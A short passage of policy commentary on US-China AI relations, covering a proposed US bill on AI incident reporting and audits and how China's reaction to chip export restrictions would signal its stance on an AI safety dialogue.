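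American politics may soon produce both a marker and a sign of reversal. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their leaders have promised to investigate chip sales to China. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member, is rewriting a bill that would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Such a law would give the US government information worth sending through the incident channel, even if its supporters were thinking only of American voters.

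China's response to the chip restrictions could reveal more than the restrictions themselves. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, and the trade truce expires soon. Retaliating with tariffs or limits on mineral exports would be normal for this trade dispute. If Beijing cancelled the AI dialogue or left the incident channel unstaffed, it would be treating AI safety as another bargaining tool. If it retaliated over trade but still sent engineers to the next AI meeting, that would be better evidence of a shift than anything the two leaders said in Shenzhen.
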